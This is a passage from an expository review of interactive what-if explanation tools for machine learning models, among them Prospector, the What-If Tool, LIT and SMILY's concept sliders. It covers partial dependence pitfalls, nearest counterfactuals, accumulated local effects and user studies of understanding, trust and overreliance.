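A partial dependence curve can expose faults in the data as well as properties of the model. In the glucose example from Krause and colleagues, the curve dipped at a level of about 105, according to Virginia Tech's *Reading Group* (2019), although one would expect the predicted risk of diabetes to rise steadily with glucose. The dip appeared because the average glucose value stood in for missing test results, and a histogram below the curve showed that most patients had exactly that value.

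At that value, the model had learned from a few patients whose glucose really was average and many whose glucose nobody had measured. Suppose 20% of the first group develop diabetes but only 8% of the second, perhaps because doctors order fewer tests for people who seem healthy. If nine in ten patients at that value have no test result, the best prediction is $0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.092$. The curve then drops from about 0.20 on either side to 0.09 in the middle.

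A user who drags a marker into this dip and sees the risk fall could conclude that 105 is an especially healthy level, when the fall reflects the missing tests. An accuracy score might not reveal the problem, since test data prepared the same way would contain the same artificial averages. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* that the treatment of missing values can strongly affect the resulting model.

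A common fix is to add a column that records whether the patient was tested. The model can then treat untested patients separately, but a user who changes an untested patient's glucose must also update the new column, or the record will contradict itself.

Perer reports that the main evaluation of Prospector was a case study in which five data scientists worked for four months on predicting the onset of diabetes in 4,000 patients. Such a study can document what a team found with the tool. But no second team worked on the same models without Prospector, so the study cannot show how much the tool contributed to those findings.

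### Editing records in the What-If Tool

Prospector's bars show one patient, while the What-If Tool opens with the whole dataset. Each record appears as a dot, which the user can position and colour by any feature, by the model's prediction or by whether the prediction was correct. Selecting a dot opens the record's fields for editing, and each time the user reruns the model, the tool shows how much the score has changed. The user can also duplicate a record to compare several edits, or replace one image with another. Wexler and colleagues estimate that an ordinary laptop can handle about 100,000 rows of tabular data, but only about 2,000 small images.

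For a numeric feature, the tool also plots the model's score at ten equally spaced points between the feature's lowest and highest values in the data. For a categorical feature, it plots the score for the most common categories. Wexler and colleagues call this a partial dependence plot even for a single record, where Goldstein and colleagues would call it an individual curve. A separate option averages the curves over all the records.

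Ten points are enough to show a smooth relationship but can miss a narrow dip or spike. If glucose ranged from 60 to 240, the points would be 20 apart, and the plot could omit a dip that occurs only at 105, between the points at 100 and 120. Users can choose a narrower range, but they first need a reason to look there.

Users can also set different classification thresholds for different groups, or have the tool choose thresholds that meet a definition of fairness. One such definition, demographic parity, requires similar shares of each group to receive the positive label. For a model that predicts high income from census records, the tool achieved demographic parity between the sexes by raising the threshold for men and lowering it for women. Unlike edits to a record, these controls change only the labels, not the underlying scores.

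In an early version of Wexler and colleagues' tool, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the dots on the screen. Users found the constant movement and the delays confusing, although designers usually favour instant feedback, so the team replaced the dots in that part of the tool with simpler tables and curves. Prospector's instant response to dragging may be easier to follow because the user mainly watches one number, but neither study compared the two designs.

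### The nearest counterfactual

Editing works well for someone who already has a change in mind. A person denied a loan by a model may instead want to know which changes would have led to approval. The What-If Tool helps answer this by finding the nearest counterfactual, the most similar record in the dataset that the model classified differently.

To measure similarity, the tool adds up differences across all the features. For a numeric feature, the difference between two records is the gap between their values divided by the feature's standard deviation $\sigma_j$. For a categorical feature, it is zero if the values match. Otherwise it is the probability that two records drawn from the dataset would share the same value. If a share $p_{jv}$ of the records has value $v$ for feature $j$, the default distance is

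$$d(x, x') = \sum_{j \in \text{numeric}} \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\sigma_j} + \sum_{\substack{j \in \text{categorical} \\ x_j \neq x'_j}} \sum_v p_{jv}^2.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 14 years for age and 12 hours for weekly work. Two people who differ by 7 years in age and 6 hours in weekly work are then $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ unit apart. If they also differ in sex, and two thirds of the dataset are men, the distance grows by $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 \approx 0.56$. The user can instead choose the square root of the sum of squared differences, which gives more weight to one large gap than to several small ones.

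Under the rule for categories, a mismatch adds less to the distance the more evenly people are spread across many categories. If 90% of the people come from one country, a difference in country adds at least 0.81, while a difference in occupation adds only 0.1 if there are ten equally common occupations. The nearest counterfactual will therefore often differ in a feature like occupation. Whether two people with different occupations really are more alike than two people from different countries depends on the purpose of the comparison. TensorBoard's release notes list a later option for users to supply their own distance function.

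Wexler and colleagues illustrate both methods with census data, using a neural network and a linear classifier to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They loaded data on 500 people and selected one on whom the models disagreed. This person had a capital gain (profit from selling assets) of $3,411, and the network gave a score of 0.336 for high income. Raising the gain to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991 and changed the classification.

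The nearest counterfactual seemed to contradict this result. The network predicted a high income for this person, who was slightly younger, worked more hours and had no capital gain. Judging from the edit alone, a smaller gain should make that prediction less likely.

A partial dependence plot showed that the network had learned to associate small capital gains with low income and large gains with high income, while a gain of zero did not clearly indicate either. About 90% of the people had no capital gain, so zero was the normal value for both rich and poor. The linear classifier's score, by contrast, could only move in one direction as the gain increased.

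The edit and the counterfactual were therefore both correct but incomplete. The edit compared only two points on a curve that fell and then rose. The counterfactual differed in age and working hours as well as capital gain, so it could not show which difference had changed the prediction. Setting the selected person's capital gain to zero and changing nothing else would be a useful extra test.

The plot's range also matters, because the gains went up to about $100,000. With the default ten points, the first two would lie at zero and about $11,000, so an analyst would need a narrower range to see how the network treats a gain of $3,411.

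### Two software bugs and a police officer's identity

Wexler and colleagues also report three case studies of people using the tool on their own models. In the first, a machine learning researcher examined a model that a large technology company was already using. The researcher loaded 2,000 records, edited some values by hand and then looked at the plots. The curve for one feature that should have mattered was flat for every record the researcher checked.

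Because the individual curves were also flat, the flat average curve could not have come from opposite effects cancelling out across those records. There might still have been a legitimate reason for the model not to use the feature, such as a second column with the same information. The researcher checked the code and found a bug, unnoticed for some time, that kept the feature from reaching the deployed model when it made predictions.

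The second case involved two models that predicted a later value of a patient's health measurement from an earlier one. A software engineer noticed that the first model's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. The engineer then plotted the training data and found that the code preparing it had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual error scores had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data. In the engineer's words, the model "was just solving a different problem". The engineer found the bug without needing to edit any values.

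In the third case, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied police stops in Boston. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether the police would search or frisk a person, using a sample from a public dataset of more than 150,000 encounters from 2011 to 2015. The inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the time and place, and the officer's identity. For many encounters, the nearest counterfactual was identical except for the officer and the date and time. The students concluded that age, gender and race were important, but were surprised to find that the officer was the most important feature.

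The tool's distance rule may have contributed to this result. If it treated the officer as a category and 500 officers had made equal numbers of stops, a different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance. A difference in gender would add 0.82 if 90% of the people stopped were men. The search would therefore strongly favour counterfactuals with a different officer. The examples still show that the predictions differed between very similar encounters. But how often the officer differs in the nearest counterfactuals is poor evidence that the officer matters more than race. A fairer comparison would change each feature separately in the same set of records and measure how often the predicted label changes.

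A strong effect of the officer's identity on the prediction could have several explanations in the real world. Some officers may be quicker to search people, or they may work in districts and on shifts where searches are more common. The model's inputs included the place and time, but these may not fully describe an officer's assignments.

None of the three case studies had a control group. The bugs were real, and finding them was valuable to the people involved, but a developer with a few lines of code might also have found a feature that never affected the output. The tool's own designers chose which cases to report. The studies show that users can make such discoveries with the tool, but controlled user studies are needed to measure how often they do and whether they are more successful with it than without it.

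### Combinations that do not occur in the data

Features in real data tend to vary together. For example, height rises with age in children, and people with a high BMI often have high glucose. Changing only one value can therefore produce a record unlike anything in the training data. The model will still return a score, but the training data provides little basis for it.

Britton gives the example of health records that include children. To calculate the partial dependence on height, the tool assigns every child the height of a tall adult, perhaps six feet. Suppose a model predicts weight, and half the people in the dataset are adults and half are six-year-olds. At six feet, it might predict 80 kilograms for the adults and 30 for the children, because age also affects the prediction. The average is 55 kilograms, an implausible weight for anyone of that height. The prediction for a six-foot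 child could just as easily be 200 kilograms, which would raise the average to 140.

Rare values cause a similar problem. Yelp's *Now You See Me* (2020) considers predictions of restaurant waiting times when only a few restaurants are open at 0°F. The curve at that temperature depends mostly on restaurants that have no training data for such weather. Yelp's remedy includes "nearby" individual curves, which stay close to each record's actual values.

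Strongly correlated features also make it hard to determine which one a model needs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measurements of the same quantity and are always equal in the data. Three models with the formulas $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ give identical predictions for every real record, but raising $x_1$ alone by one unit changes their outputs by 1, 0 and 10. Each result correctly describes how that model responds to an altered input. It is misleading only if the user takes it to describe real cases, where the two measurements change together.

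Like Prospector, the What-If Tool changes one feature value while holding the others fixed, in both its edits and its partial dependence plots. Wexler and colleagues nevertheless contrast the two tools, describing Prospector as relying on independent features. The What-If Tool does make correlations easier to notice, because users can plot features against each other and examine groups defined by two features at once. A user who notices a correlation still has to decide which other values to change.

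Even if the altered record is realistic, the new prediction can be a misleading guide to treatment. Britton recalls a model of pneumonia risk that had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors knew that patients with asthma were in greater danger and treated them aggressively, which improved their outcomes. In a tool like Prospector, switching asthma from "no" to "yes" would lower the predicted risk, which would accurately reflect the model but be dangerous as medical advice. Similarly, the changes that Prospector lists as reducing a patient's predicted risk may not improve the patient's health.

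### Staying close to the data

One remedy for unrealistic combinations is to replace partial dependence with accumulated local effects, a method developed by the statisticians Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu. It divides the range of a feature into short intervals. Within each interval, it uses only the records whose values already lie there, moves them from the lower end to the upper end, and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these average changes gives the curve:

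$$\mathrm{ALE}_f(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in I_k} \left[\mathrm{pred}\left(x_i^{f \leftarrow z_k}\right) - \mathrm{pred}\left(x_i^{f \leftarrow z_{k-1}}\right)\right].$$

Here $z_0, z_1, \ldots$ are the interval endpoints, and $I_k$ is the set of $n_k$ records in interval $k$. A final step shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

In the dataset of adults and six-year-olds, the interval from 170 to 180 centimetres contains only adults. The accumulated local effects method compares their predicted weights at 170 and 180 centimetres, without making predictions for a child of that height. It also takes less computation. With 100,000 records and a grid of ten values, partial dependence requires a million predictions for one feature, while accumulated local effects requires two per record, or 200,000, regardless of the number of intervals.

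The method averages within each interval, so opposite effects can still cancel out. For the three models above, it gives slopes of 1, 0 and 10, the same as direct edits, so it also does not show which of two duplicate measurements matters. The curve combines small changes in different people, so it does not predict what will happen when a user drags one person's marker across the whole range. The method can replace the average plot, but a slider for individual records needs another safeguard.

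Goldstein and colleagues mark the record's real value on each individual curve, a simple safeguard that shows the viewer how far each part of the curve lies from an actual observation. Prospector's greyed-out values help with single features, but not with implausible combinations of values that are each possible alone, such as a height of six feet and an age of six.

The nearest counterfactual is a record from the dataset, so it avoids invented combinations of feature values, but it usually differs from the selected record in several ways at once. It also depends on which records the user has loaded. Among 500 people, the nearest one with a different classification may not be very similar. A real record can also contain faulty values, such as averages used in place of missing glucose test results.

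The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), a newer program from Google, combines editing with real examples. *New features and new data modalities in LIT* (Wexler, 2021) describes a function for tabular data that uses nearby records to search for the smallest changes that alter a prediction. This can narrow a long list of differences to the few that affect the prediction. But copying only some values from another record can again create a combination that no real person has, so the user still has to check whether the result is plausible.

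### The tools in 2026

Google has done little work on the What-If Tool in recent years. It remains available for notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. In November 2026, PyPI's *witwidget* still listed version 1.8.1, from October 2021, as the current release. Repository Stats' *what-if-tool* showed only six changes to the main code between January 2022 and February 2025. The developers now describe the tool as unsupported in TensorBoard, where it first appeared, and direct users to LIT.

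LIT began as a tool for language models. Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2020) described it as building on lessons from the What-If Tool. Version 0.4, released in November 2021, added support for images and tables, partial dependence plots and TCAV. Google later changed "Language" to "Learning" in the name to reflect the wider range of data.

LIT is an incomplete replacement for the What-If Tool. Its official website, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, describes LIT's support for tables and images as preliminary and still recommends the What-If Tool for general-purpose models. LIT's development has also slowed. Its latest release, version 1.3.1, dates from December 2024 according to Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) and was still current in November 2026, although PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes the project as under active development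 by a small team.

LIT combines data editing and TCAV in one program, which Wexler and colleagues had suggested as a future direction for the What-If Tool. For example, an analyst could use TCAV to test whether a text classifier is sensitive to a concept related to gender, then check the result on actual inputs by changing the pronouns in several sentences and seeing whether the predictions change.

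The two methods are separate functions in LIT, and neither PAIR nor Wexler lists a feature that lets a user move an input along a CAV with a slider.

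## What people learn from what-if controls

Unlike the case studies of Prospector and the What-If Tool, later experiments compared people who had controls with people who had a fixed explanation of the same model. They measured several outcomes that are easy to confuse. A loan officer who has used a slider for an applicant's income may better predict what the model will do with the next applicant, make better lending decisions, trust the model more, or like the interface. In the largest experiments, the controls helped people predict the model's output, made no measurable difference to their decisions, and often led them to find the help more useful. The findings on trust conflict. People with the controls also took several minutes longer.

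### Predicting the model's output

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 199 crowd workers tried to work out how an algorithm judged applicants to a master's programme. The algorithm was a linear model that used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to place each applicant in one of four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept". One group saw only a list of the attributes. Two groups could browse a fixed set of profiles with the algorithm's decisions, and two could change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision. Within each pair, one group also had a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed.

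Everyone then took a quiz with 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Some questions hid an attribute's name, so that participants could not rely on a general belief that, say, high grades help. The group averages, calculated from the paper's regression results, were:

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
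| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Controls | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Controls and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People with the controls gave 1.8 more correct answers without the bar chart and 1.5 more with it, but took a little over four minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report slightly larger differences, about two answers and 4.75 minutes, which match a comparison that counts the attribute-list group as static. They found no evidence that the benefit depended on education or technical literacy.

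According to the paper, participants used the interfaces to answer the quiz. Someone with the controls could enter a profile from a question and read off the decision, so part of the gain may come from looking up answers. The controls also let users try any profile they liked, while the fixed version without the chart had only 20 profiles. Seeing more relevant cases might have helped just as much without adjustable controls.

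An experiment on static explanations makes this more plausible. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation with feature importance scores and two kinds of counterfactual, one giving a single alternative value and the other a range. Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding of the model and willingness to rely on it over no explanation. A person can discover a similar range by dragging a slider. Neither experiment compared a slider with a printed range, so they don't show whether the dragging itself adds anything.

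### Making decisions with the model's help

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether what-if controls improve people's own judgments. They ran three tasks, each with 1,296 crowd workers. In the first, participants read records of US defendants and predicted whether each person would violate the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they read similar records and predicted whether each person would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

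The static version showed the model's prediction and highlighted the features that influenced it. The interactive version also let participants edit a defendant's record with sliders, buttons and menus, or delete words from a biography. After a few practice examples, each person judged 20 cases, half of which differed from the model's training data. In the pretrial task, for example, the model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or older, and the unfamiliar cases involved younger defendants.

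Accuracy did not differ significantly between interactive and static explanations in any task. Liu and colleagues chose a sample size that gave a 95% chance of detecting a small effect, so this result is more informative than a null result from a small study. In the profession task, seeing the model's predictions while judging improved accuracy, but the interactive controls did not improve it further.

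This does not contradict the admissions experiment. A what-if control shows what the model would predict for a different defendant, but to decide well, a person needs to know whether the prediction for this defendant is right. On familiar cases in the pretrial task, the model was right 68.4% of the time and unaided participants 60.9%, so someone who copied every prediction without understanding the model would have gained 7.5 percentage points. On unfamiliar cases, the model was right 55.0% of the time and unaided participants 55.9%. Understanding the model could help there only if it showed people which predictions to reject.

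Participants in the interactive groups took 12 minutes, while the others took 7. The controls do not account for all of the difference, because one of the other groups had only two practice examples instead of five or six. The participants were not judges, and judges might use the same controls differently.

### Trust and reliance

More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In the admissions experiment, average trust in the four groups given an explanation was at most 0.24 points higher than in the attribute-list group on a seven-point scale, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Some participants objected to any algorithm deciding admissions, and understanding this one better did not address that objection.

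In a simulated loan task, Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, found that average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. But the study divided 15 people among four conditions, so each average rests on about four people. Sunny also observed that participants accepted a deliberately flawed model more readily when they could follow or challenge its reasoning, which would be harmful if the result holds in larger samples.

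Questionnaires also don't show whether people act on their trust. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with a model's advice. Some used a dashboard that combined what-if controls with four other kinds of explanation, while others got the same explanations through a chat assistant. Users of both interfaces relied on the model too much, and a version of the assistant powered by a large language model made this worse. Because dashboard users got all five kinds of explanation together, the study can't show whether the what-if controls caused the overreliance.

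In a cleaner comparison, Liu and colleagues found that participants with interactive explanations accepted the model's wrong predictions about as often as those with static ones. The controls did not significantly increase misplaced trust, but they did not reduce it either, although reducing it was one of the reasons for building them.

Training in machine learning may not protect people from misplaced trust. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine an income model through two widely used sets of plots, without sliders. On average, each person noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared. One problem, a spike at age 38, resembled the dip in Prospector's glucose curve. It appeared because the researchers had replaced the real ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age.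 Only four people questioned the spike. Another participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicion, and on average they still considered it ready for use. A what-if control for age would have let the first group compare 37, 38 and 39 directly. Kaur and colleagues did not test whether people would make that comparison, and someone who already finds the spike reasonable has little reason to.

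### Liking the controls

People tend to like what-if controls even when the controls do not improve their performance. In both of Liu and colleagues' defendant tasks, participants who had the controls while judging were more likely to say the assistance was useful than those with static explanations. There was no significant difference in the profession task.

*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies of a dashboard for patients and healthcare workers. The dashboard combined what-if controls with charts of patient data, important risk factors and recommendations. Users could change things a patient can influence, such as physical activity, but not age or gender. In interviews about an early mock-up, 6 of 11 healthcare professionals could not work out how to see the effect of lower blood sugar. The team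 concluded that the interactive parts were hard to find, so they marked them with icons.

A second study tested a working version with 45 healthcare professionals and 51 patients. All the professionals and 45 of the patients correctly suggested ways to reduce a patient's risk, but 14 professionals and 22 patients did not sufficiently justify their correct answers. Success rates were lower for comparing a patient with others, at 73% for professionals and 65% for patients. Nearly everyone was positive about using the dashboard, including 48 of the patients, most of whom mentioned seeing the risk change as they changed the values.

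These results show that people could use the dashboard and wanted to. Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test a group without the what-if controls, and participants mostly relied on the charts of patient data, so the success rates are weak evidence of what the controls added. The study also did not follow patients to see whether their motivation led to more exercise or lower blood sugar.

Recent studies often compare ways of presenting what-if controls without testing the effect of the controls themselves. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) gave participants a chat assistant and a dashboard for the same heart-disease classifier, both with what-if analysis. Participants saw the two as complementary, and all three people interviewed recommended combining them. These findings can help a designer choose an interface, but they can't show what effect the controls have,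 because both versions included them.

### Why the controls help or fail

Immediate feedback is the most obvious explanation for the better quiz scores. A person with a control can change one attribute and see the result, whereas two fixed profiles usually differ in many ways. The admissions experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the people with controls also spent longer and could see more cases.

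Coarse feedback can also mislead. If an applicant's score is 10 points below the next category, changing an attribute to raise it by 6 points doesn't change the decision, and the user may conclude that the attribute doesn't matter. The bar chart in Cheng and colleagues' interface marked the category boundaries, which may be why people with both the chart and the controls had the highest average.

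Some people do not know what to try with what-if controls. In pilot sessions for Liu and colleagues' study, participants either ignored the controls or played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". Before the main experiment, the researchers added a video and a reminder to use the controls, but the experiment still found no gain in accuracy.

Others may test only what they already believe. Someone convinced that young people reoffend may move the age slider, see the prediction change and stop there. Liu and colleagues suggest that the controls reinforced biases of this kind. In the pretrial task, people with interactive explanations named age more often as a reason for their decisions, and prior convictions less often. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. This evidence is only suggestive, because people in the pretrial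 task also named the type of offence more often, which is not a demographic feature, and race was among the three features most correlated with reoffending in the second dataset. A study could test this directly by recording which controls people moved and whether they tried anything that could have proved them wrong.

Another proposed weakness is that people change one feature at a time and so miss effects that depend on a combination, as in the example model where risk rose only if both glucose and BMI were high. The studies by Cheng, Liu and Bhattacharya and their colleagues could not test this because all three used linear models. In a linear model, changing a feature by a given amount shifts the underlying score equally, whatever the other values are. The benefit Cheng and colleagues found may therefore be smaller for models with strong interactions.

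Designers still favour changing one feature at a time, partly because it takes little computation. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) proposes an interface that plots the effect of each feature separately, so the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of features. With 10 features and 20 values for each, it needs 200 predictions, while covering every pair of features would take 18,000.

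Changing one feature at a time also ignores correlations between features, which *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) advises designers to take into account. The paper quotes an expert who would adjust a patient's medicines and doses to see how blood pressure changes. As in the asthma example, the model's prediction may be a poor guide to treatment, so a clinician who understands the model and likes the controls could still choose the wrong drug.

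He and colleagues attribute overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands something better than one does. They inferred this from their results and did not test it separately. The admissions experiment is a partial check because it measured both real and perceived understanding. People who saw only the list of attributes rated their understanding at 4.7 out of 7 but answered only 39% of the questions correctly. The controls raised both the ratings and the scores. People were therefore overconfident even without the controls, and the averages do not clearly show that the controls made them more so.

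An illusion of control is a different error, in which people overestimate their influence over an outcome. A rejected applicant can move every slider without affecting the lender's decision or the model behind it. Sunny suggests that a sense of agency explains the higher trust in interactive explanations, but did not measure participants' sense of agency. A study could test this by letting some participants move the sliders while others watch a recording of the same moves. Both groups would see the same information, so any difference in trust would come from having control.

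## Concept sliders that retrieve real examples

SMILY's sliders change which past cases, with their diagnoses, a pathologist sees. Prospector and the What-If Tool instead show how a prediction changes when the input changes.

Cai and colleagues designed the tool with three pathologists over several months. One difficult decision in prostate cancer is the Gleason grade, which indicates how severe the cancer is likely to be. Different grades can look alike, and a key difference between grades 3 and 4 is how much the glands have fused. Pathologists who are unsure often look in textbooks or online for similar images, especially ones with other diagnoses, so that they don't overlook an alternative. The kind of similarity they need changes as they work, so a feature such as inflammation might be relevant at one point and distracting at another.

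### From a tissue image to past cases

*Similar Image Search for Histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes the search engine behind SMILY. It turns a patch of 300 by 300 pixels, which has 270,000 colour values, into an embedding of 128 numbers. The network was trained on about 500 million photographs of animals, trees, manufactured objects and other things, in 18,000 classes, with no images of tissue. During training it processed three photographs at a time, two from the same class and one from another, and learned to give the matching pair more similar embeddings.

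The engine computes embeddings for the whole archive in advance. Tissue has no natural upright position, so the engine rotates and mirrors each patch and stores all eight orientations. When a pathologist submits an image, the engine computes its embedding and finds the nearest stored embeddings. SMILY shows about 15 results per page.

Hegde and colleagues tested the engine on 127,000 patches from 45 slides, with queries from 15 other slides. For prostate tissue, at least one of the top five results showed the same structure as the query, such as an artery or a nerve, 63.9% of the time. The rate was 45.2% for an older method with hand-designed image features and 28.3% for random selection. With queries from the breast, colon and prostate, the engine found the right structure 65.3% of the time, but the right structure in the right organ only 40.0% of the time.

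A search result showing an artery from the wrong organ may or may not be an error, depending on why the pathologist is searching. Two images can be similar in organ, staining, cancer type or structures, and no single ranking can prioritize all of these. Hegde and colleagues suggest that a search engine should return varied results when it has no information about the user's purpose, and that interactive tools could then narrow them.

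### Three ways to redirect a search

SMILY has three such tools, and none of them changes the network:

- **Refine by region.** The pathologist crops the image to one gland, for example, and the crop becomes the new query. SMILY compares it with stored crops of about the same size.
- **Refine by example.** The pathologist marks results that show the right feature. SMILY averages their embeddings and searches from that point, ignoring the original image.
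- **Refine by concept.** The pathologist moves a slider with a name such as "Fused Glands" to get more or less of that concept.

Cropping works only if the feature occupies one part of the image, and marking examples works only if the results already include good ones. A slider has neither limitation and can retrieve images showing a concept that is missing from both the query and the current results. For example, a pathologist can use one to find similar tissue with more fused glands.

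If $q$ is the query's embedding, $v$ is the slider's CAV and $t$ is its setting, SMILY searches from the point

$$q' = q + t\,v.$$

At a setting of +0.5, the slider adds half the CAV to the query's embedding and retrieves the stored images nearest to the result. A negative setting subtracts the CAV. The interface shows only real images, even if the shifted point does not match any real tissue.

### When the slider goes too far

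Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the second of which measured gland fusion. The query is $(1, 0)$ and the CAV is $(0, 1)$. The archive holds three images: A at $(1, 0.1)$, B at $(0.9, 0.6)$ and C at $(0.2, 1)$. The distances from the shifted query are:

| Slider | Search point | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.28 | A |
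| +0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.94 | B |
| +2 | (1, 2) | 1.90 | 1.40 | 1.28 | C |

At +0.5 the slider retrieves image B, which has more fusion than the query and is otherwise nearly the same, as the pathologist wants. At +2 the nearest image is C, which has the most fusion but no longer resembles the query, because its first number is 0.2 instead of 1.

The reason becomes clear if one expands the squared distance from the shifted query to a stored image $x$, with a CAV of length one:

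$$\|x - (q + t v)\|^2 = \|x - q\|^2 - 2t\,v \cdot (x - q) + t^2.$$

The term $t^2$ is the same for every image, so it does not affect the ranking. The ranking depends on closeness to the original query and distance along the CAV, and a higher slider setting gives more weight to the distance along the CAV. In the example, B overtakes A at a setting of 0.36, and C overtakes B at about 1.59. At very high settings, closeness to the query hardly matters, so every patient's search returns the same few images, those furthest along the CAV.

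This probably explains why Cai and colleagues found that setting the slider for more fused glands to its maximum sometimes returned tissue that was "beyond fused". One pathologist worried about pushing the search towards a preferred answer, and wanted a way to change the visual features while keeping the diagnostic category. Another noticed that a slider had gone "a little too far" and moved it back.

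A nearest-neighbour search always returns an image, even if none in the archive is close. In the example, the distance to the best match is 0.10, then 0.14, then 1.28, but a user who sees only the pictures would not know that the last match is so poor. The interface could warn the user when this distance is unusually large compared with the spacing between stored images.

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, used a check of this kind on a network trained to recognise individual gorillas. They found a direction that separated males from females, moved each photograph's middle-layer activations along it, and recorded which other gorilla the network then matched to the photograph. They counted a photograph as degraded if its final embedding lay further from its nearest neighbour than 99% of the stored embeddings lay from theirs. With a moderate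 push, 24% of the photographs switched from a same-sex match to an opposite-sex one, and fewer than 1% were degraded. Equally strong pushes in random directions switched fewer than 4%. Stronger pushes along the sex direction switched more matches but degraded nearly all the photographs.

For age, Nolting and colleagues found no range in which matches changed substantially without widespread degradation. The useful length of a slider can therefore differ between concepts, so giving every slider the same scale may make some too long.

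### Ratings without knowing the tool

Cai and colleagues tested whether each tool changed the results as intended. They showed two pathologists pairs of result sets, one with refinement and one without, in random positions. Without knowing which set was which, the pathologists rated on a seven-point scale how strongly the target concept was present.

| Tool | Average rating with the tool | Average rating without it | Cases with more of the concept |
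|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 5.3 | 2.8 | 88% |
| Examples | 4.6 | 2.8 | 82% |
| Concept slider | 5.4 | 2.6 | 99% |

The region test used ten images in which the important gland filled only about a quarter of the picture. The slider and example tools were both tested on another set of 40 images and four concepts: fused glands, tubular glands, the amount of stroma (supporting tissue) and overstaining with the dye eosin. The slider's results can therefore be compared fairly with those of the example tool, but not with those of the region tool. Refining by example made the results worse in 7% of cases, either because the original results contained no good examples or because the chosen examples mixed several concepts.

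The ratings show that the sliders bring up more of the named concept. But results can be rated highly without remaining relevant to the patient. In the worked example, image C would get the highest rating for fusion, although it is the least useful match. Cai and colleagues also report that the sliders had fewer unintended effects than the examples did. A more demanding test would also rate, at several slider settings, how closely the results resemble the query in other respects.

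### Twelve pathologists and six disputed images

Cai and colleagues then asked 12 pathologists to diagnose prostate images with SMILY and with a conventional interface that listed the most similar images in a grid. The pathologists had 1 to 20 years of experience after specialist training. Each analysed six images on which other pathologists had disagreed, three with each interface. Two of the images lay on the border between grades, two had an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two contained a mixture of patterns.

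Participants rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.7). They also reported less effort (2.8 compared with 3.3) but no difference in frustration. They trusted SMILY more, rating it higher on both capability (6.0 compared with 4.7) and benevolence, roughly the belief that a system serves its user's interests (5.8 compared with 2.6). All 12 participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally".

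The interface had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy or on participants' confidence in their diagnoses. But the study produced only 36 diagnoses with each interface, too few to establish that accuracy was the same. If each diagnosis was scored as either right or wrong and accuracy was around 70%, a difference would have had to exceed about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

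The study also can't show how much the sliders contributed, because participants had all the refinement tools at once. They could also filter the results by diagnosis, group them into visual subtypes and view a scatterplot of their distances from the query. The conventional interface offered only the ranked list, so any of these features could account for the better ratings. Isolating the effect of the sliders would require comparing the full version of SMILY with one that lacks only the sliders.

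The activity logs and interviews give some idea of how the sliders helped. Participants took a median of 15 seconds per round to refine by concept and 86 seconds to refine by example, which required them to pick images and then decide whether the new results were better. One participant kept choosing examples with a lot of stroma because all the available results contained it, then used a slider to get out of this loop. Others moved the "Fused Glands" slider back and forth to see a range of cases between grades 3 and 4 and judge where their own case belonged.

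One participant said that seeing a concept's name in the list of sliders could also prompt an idea that would not otherwise have come to mind. This partly addresses the problem in Liu and colleagues' pilot sessions, where people with what-if controls did not know what to try. It also means that the designers' choice of concepts influences which possibilities a pathologist considers. Participants asked for more concepts, including cell division and benign look-alikes of cancer.

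### Negative settings and look-alikes

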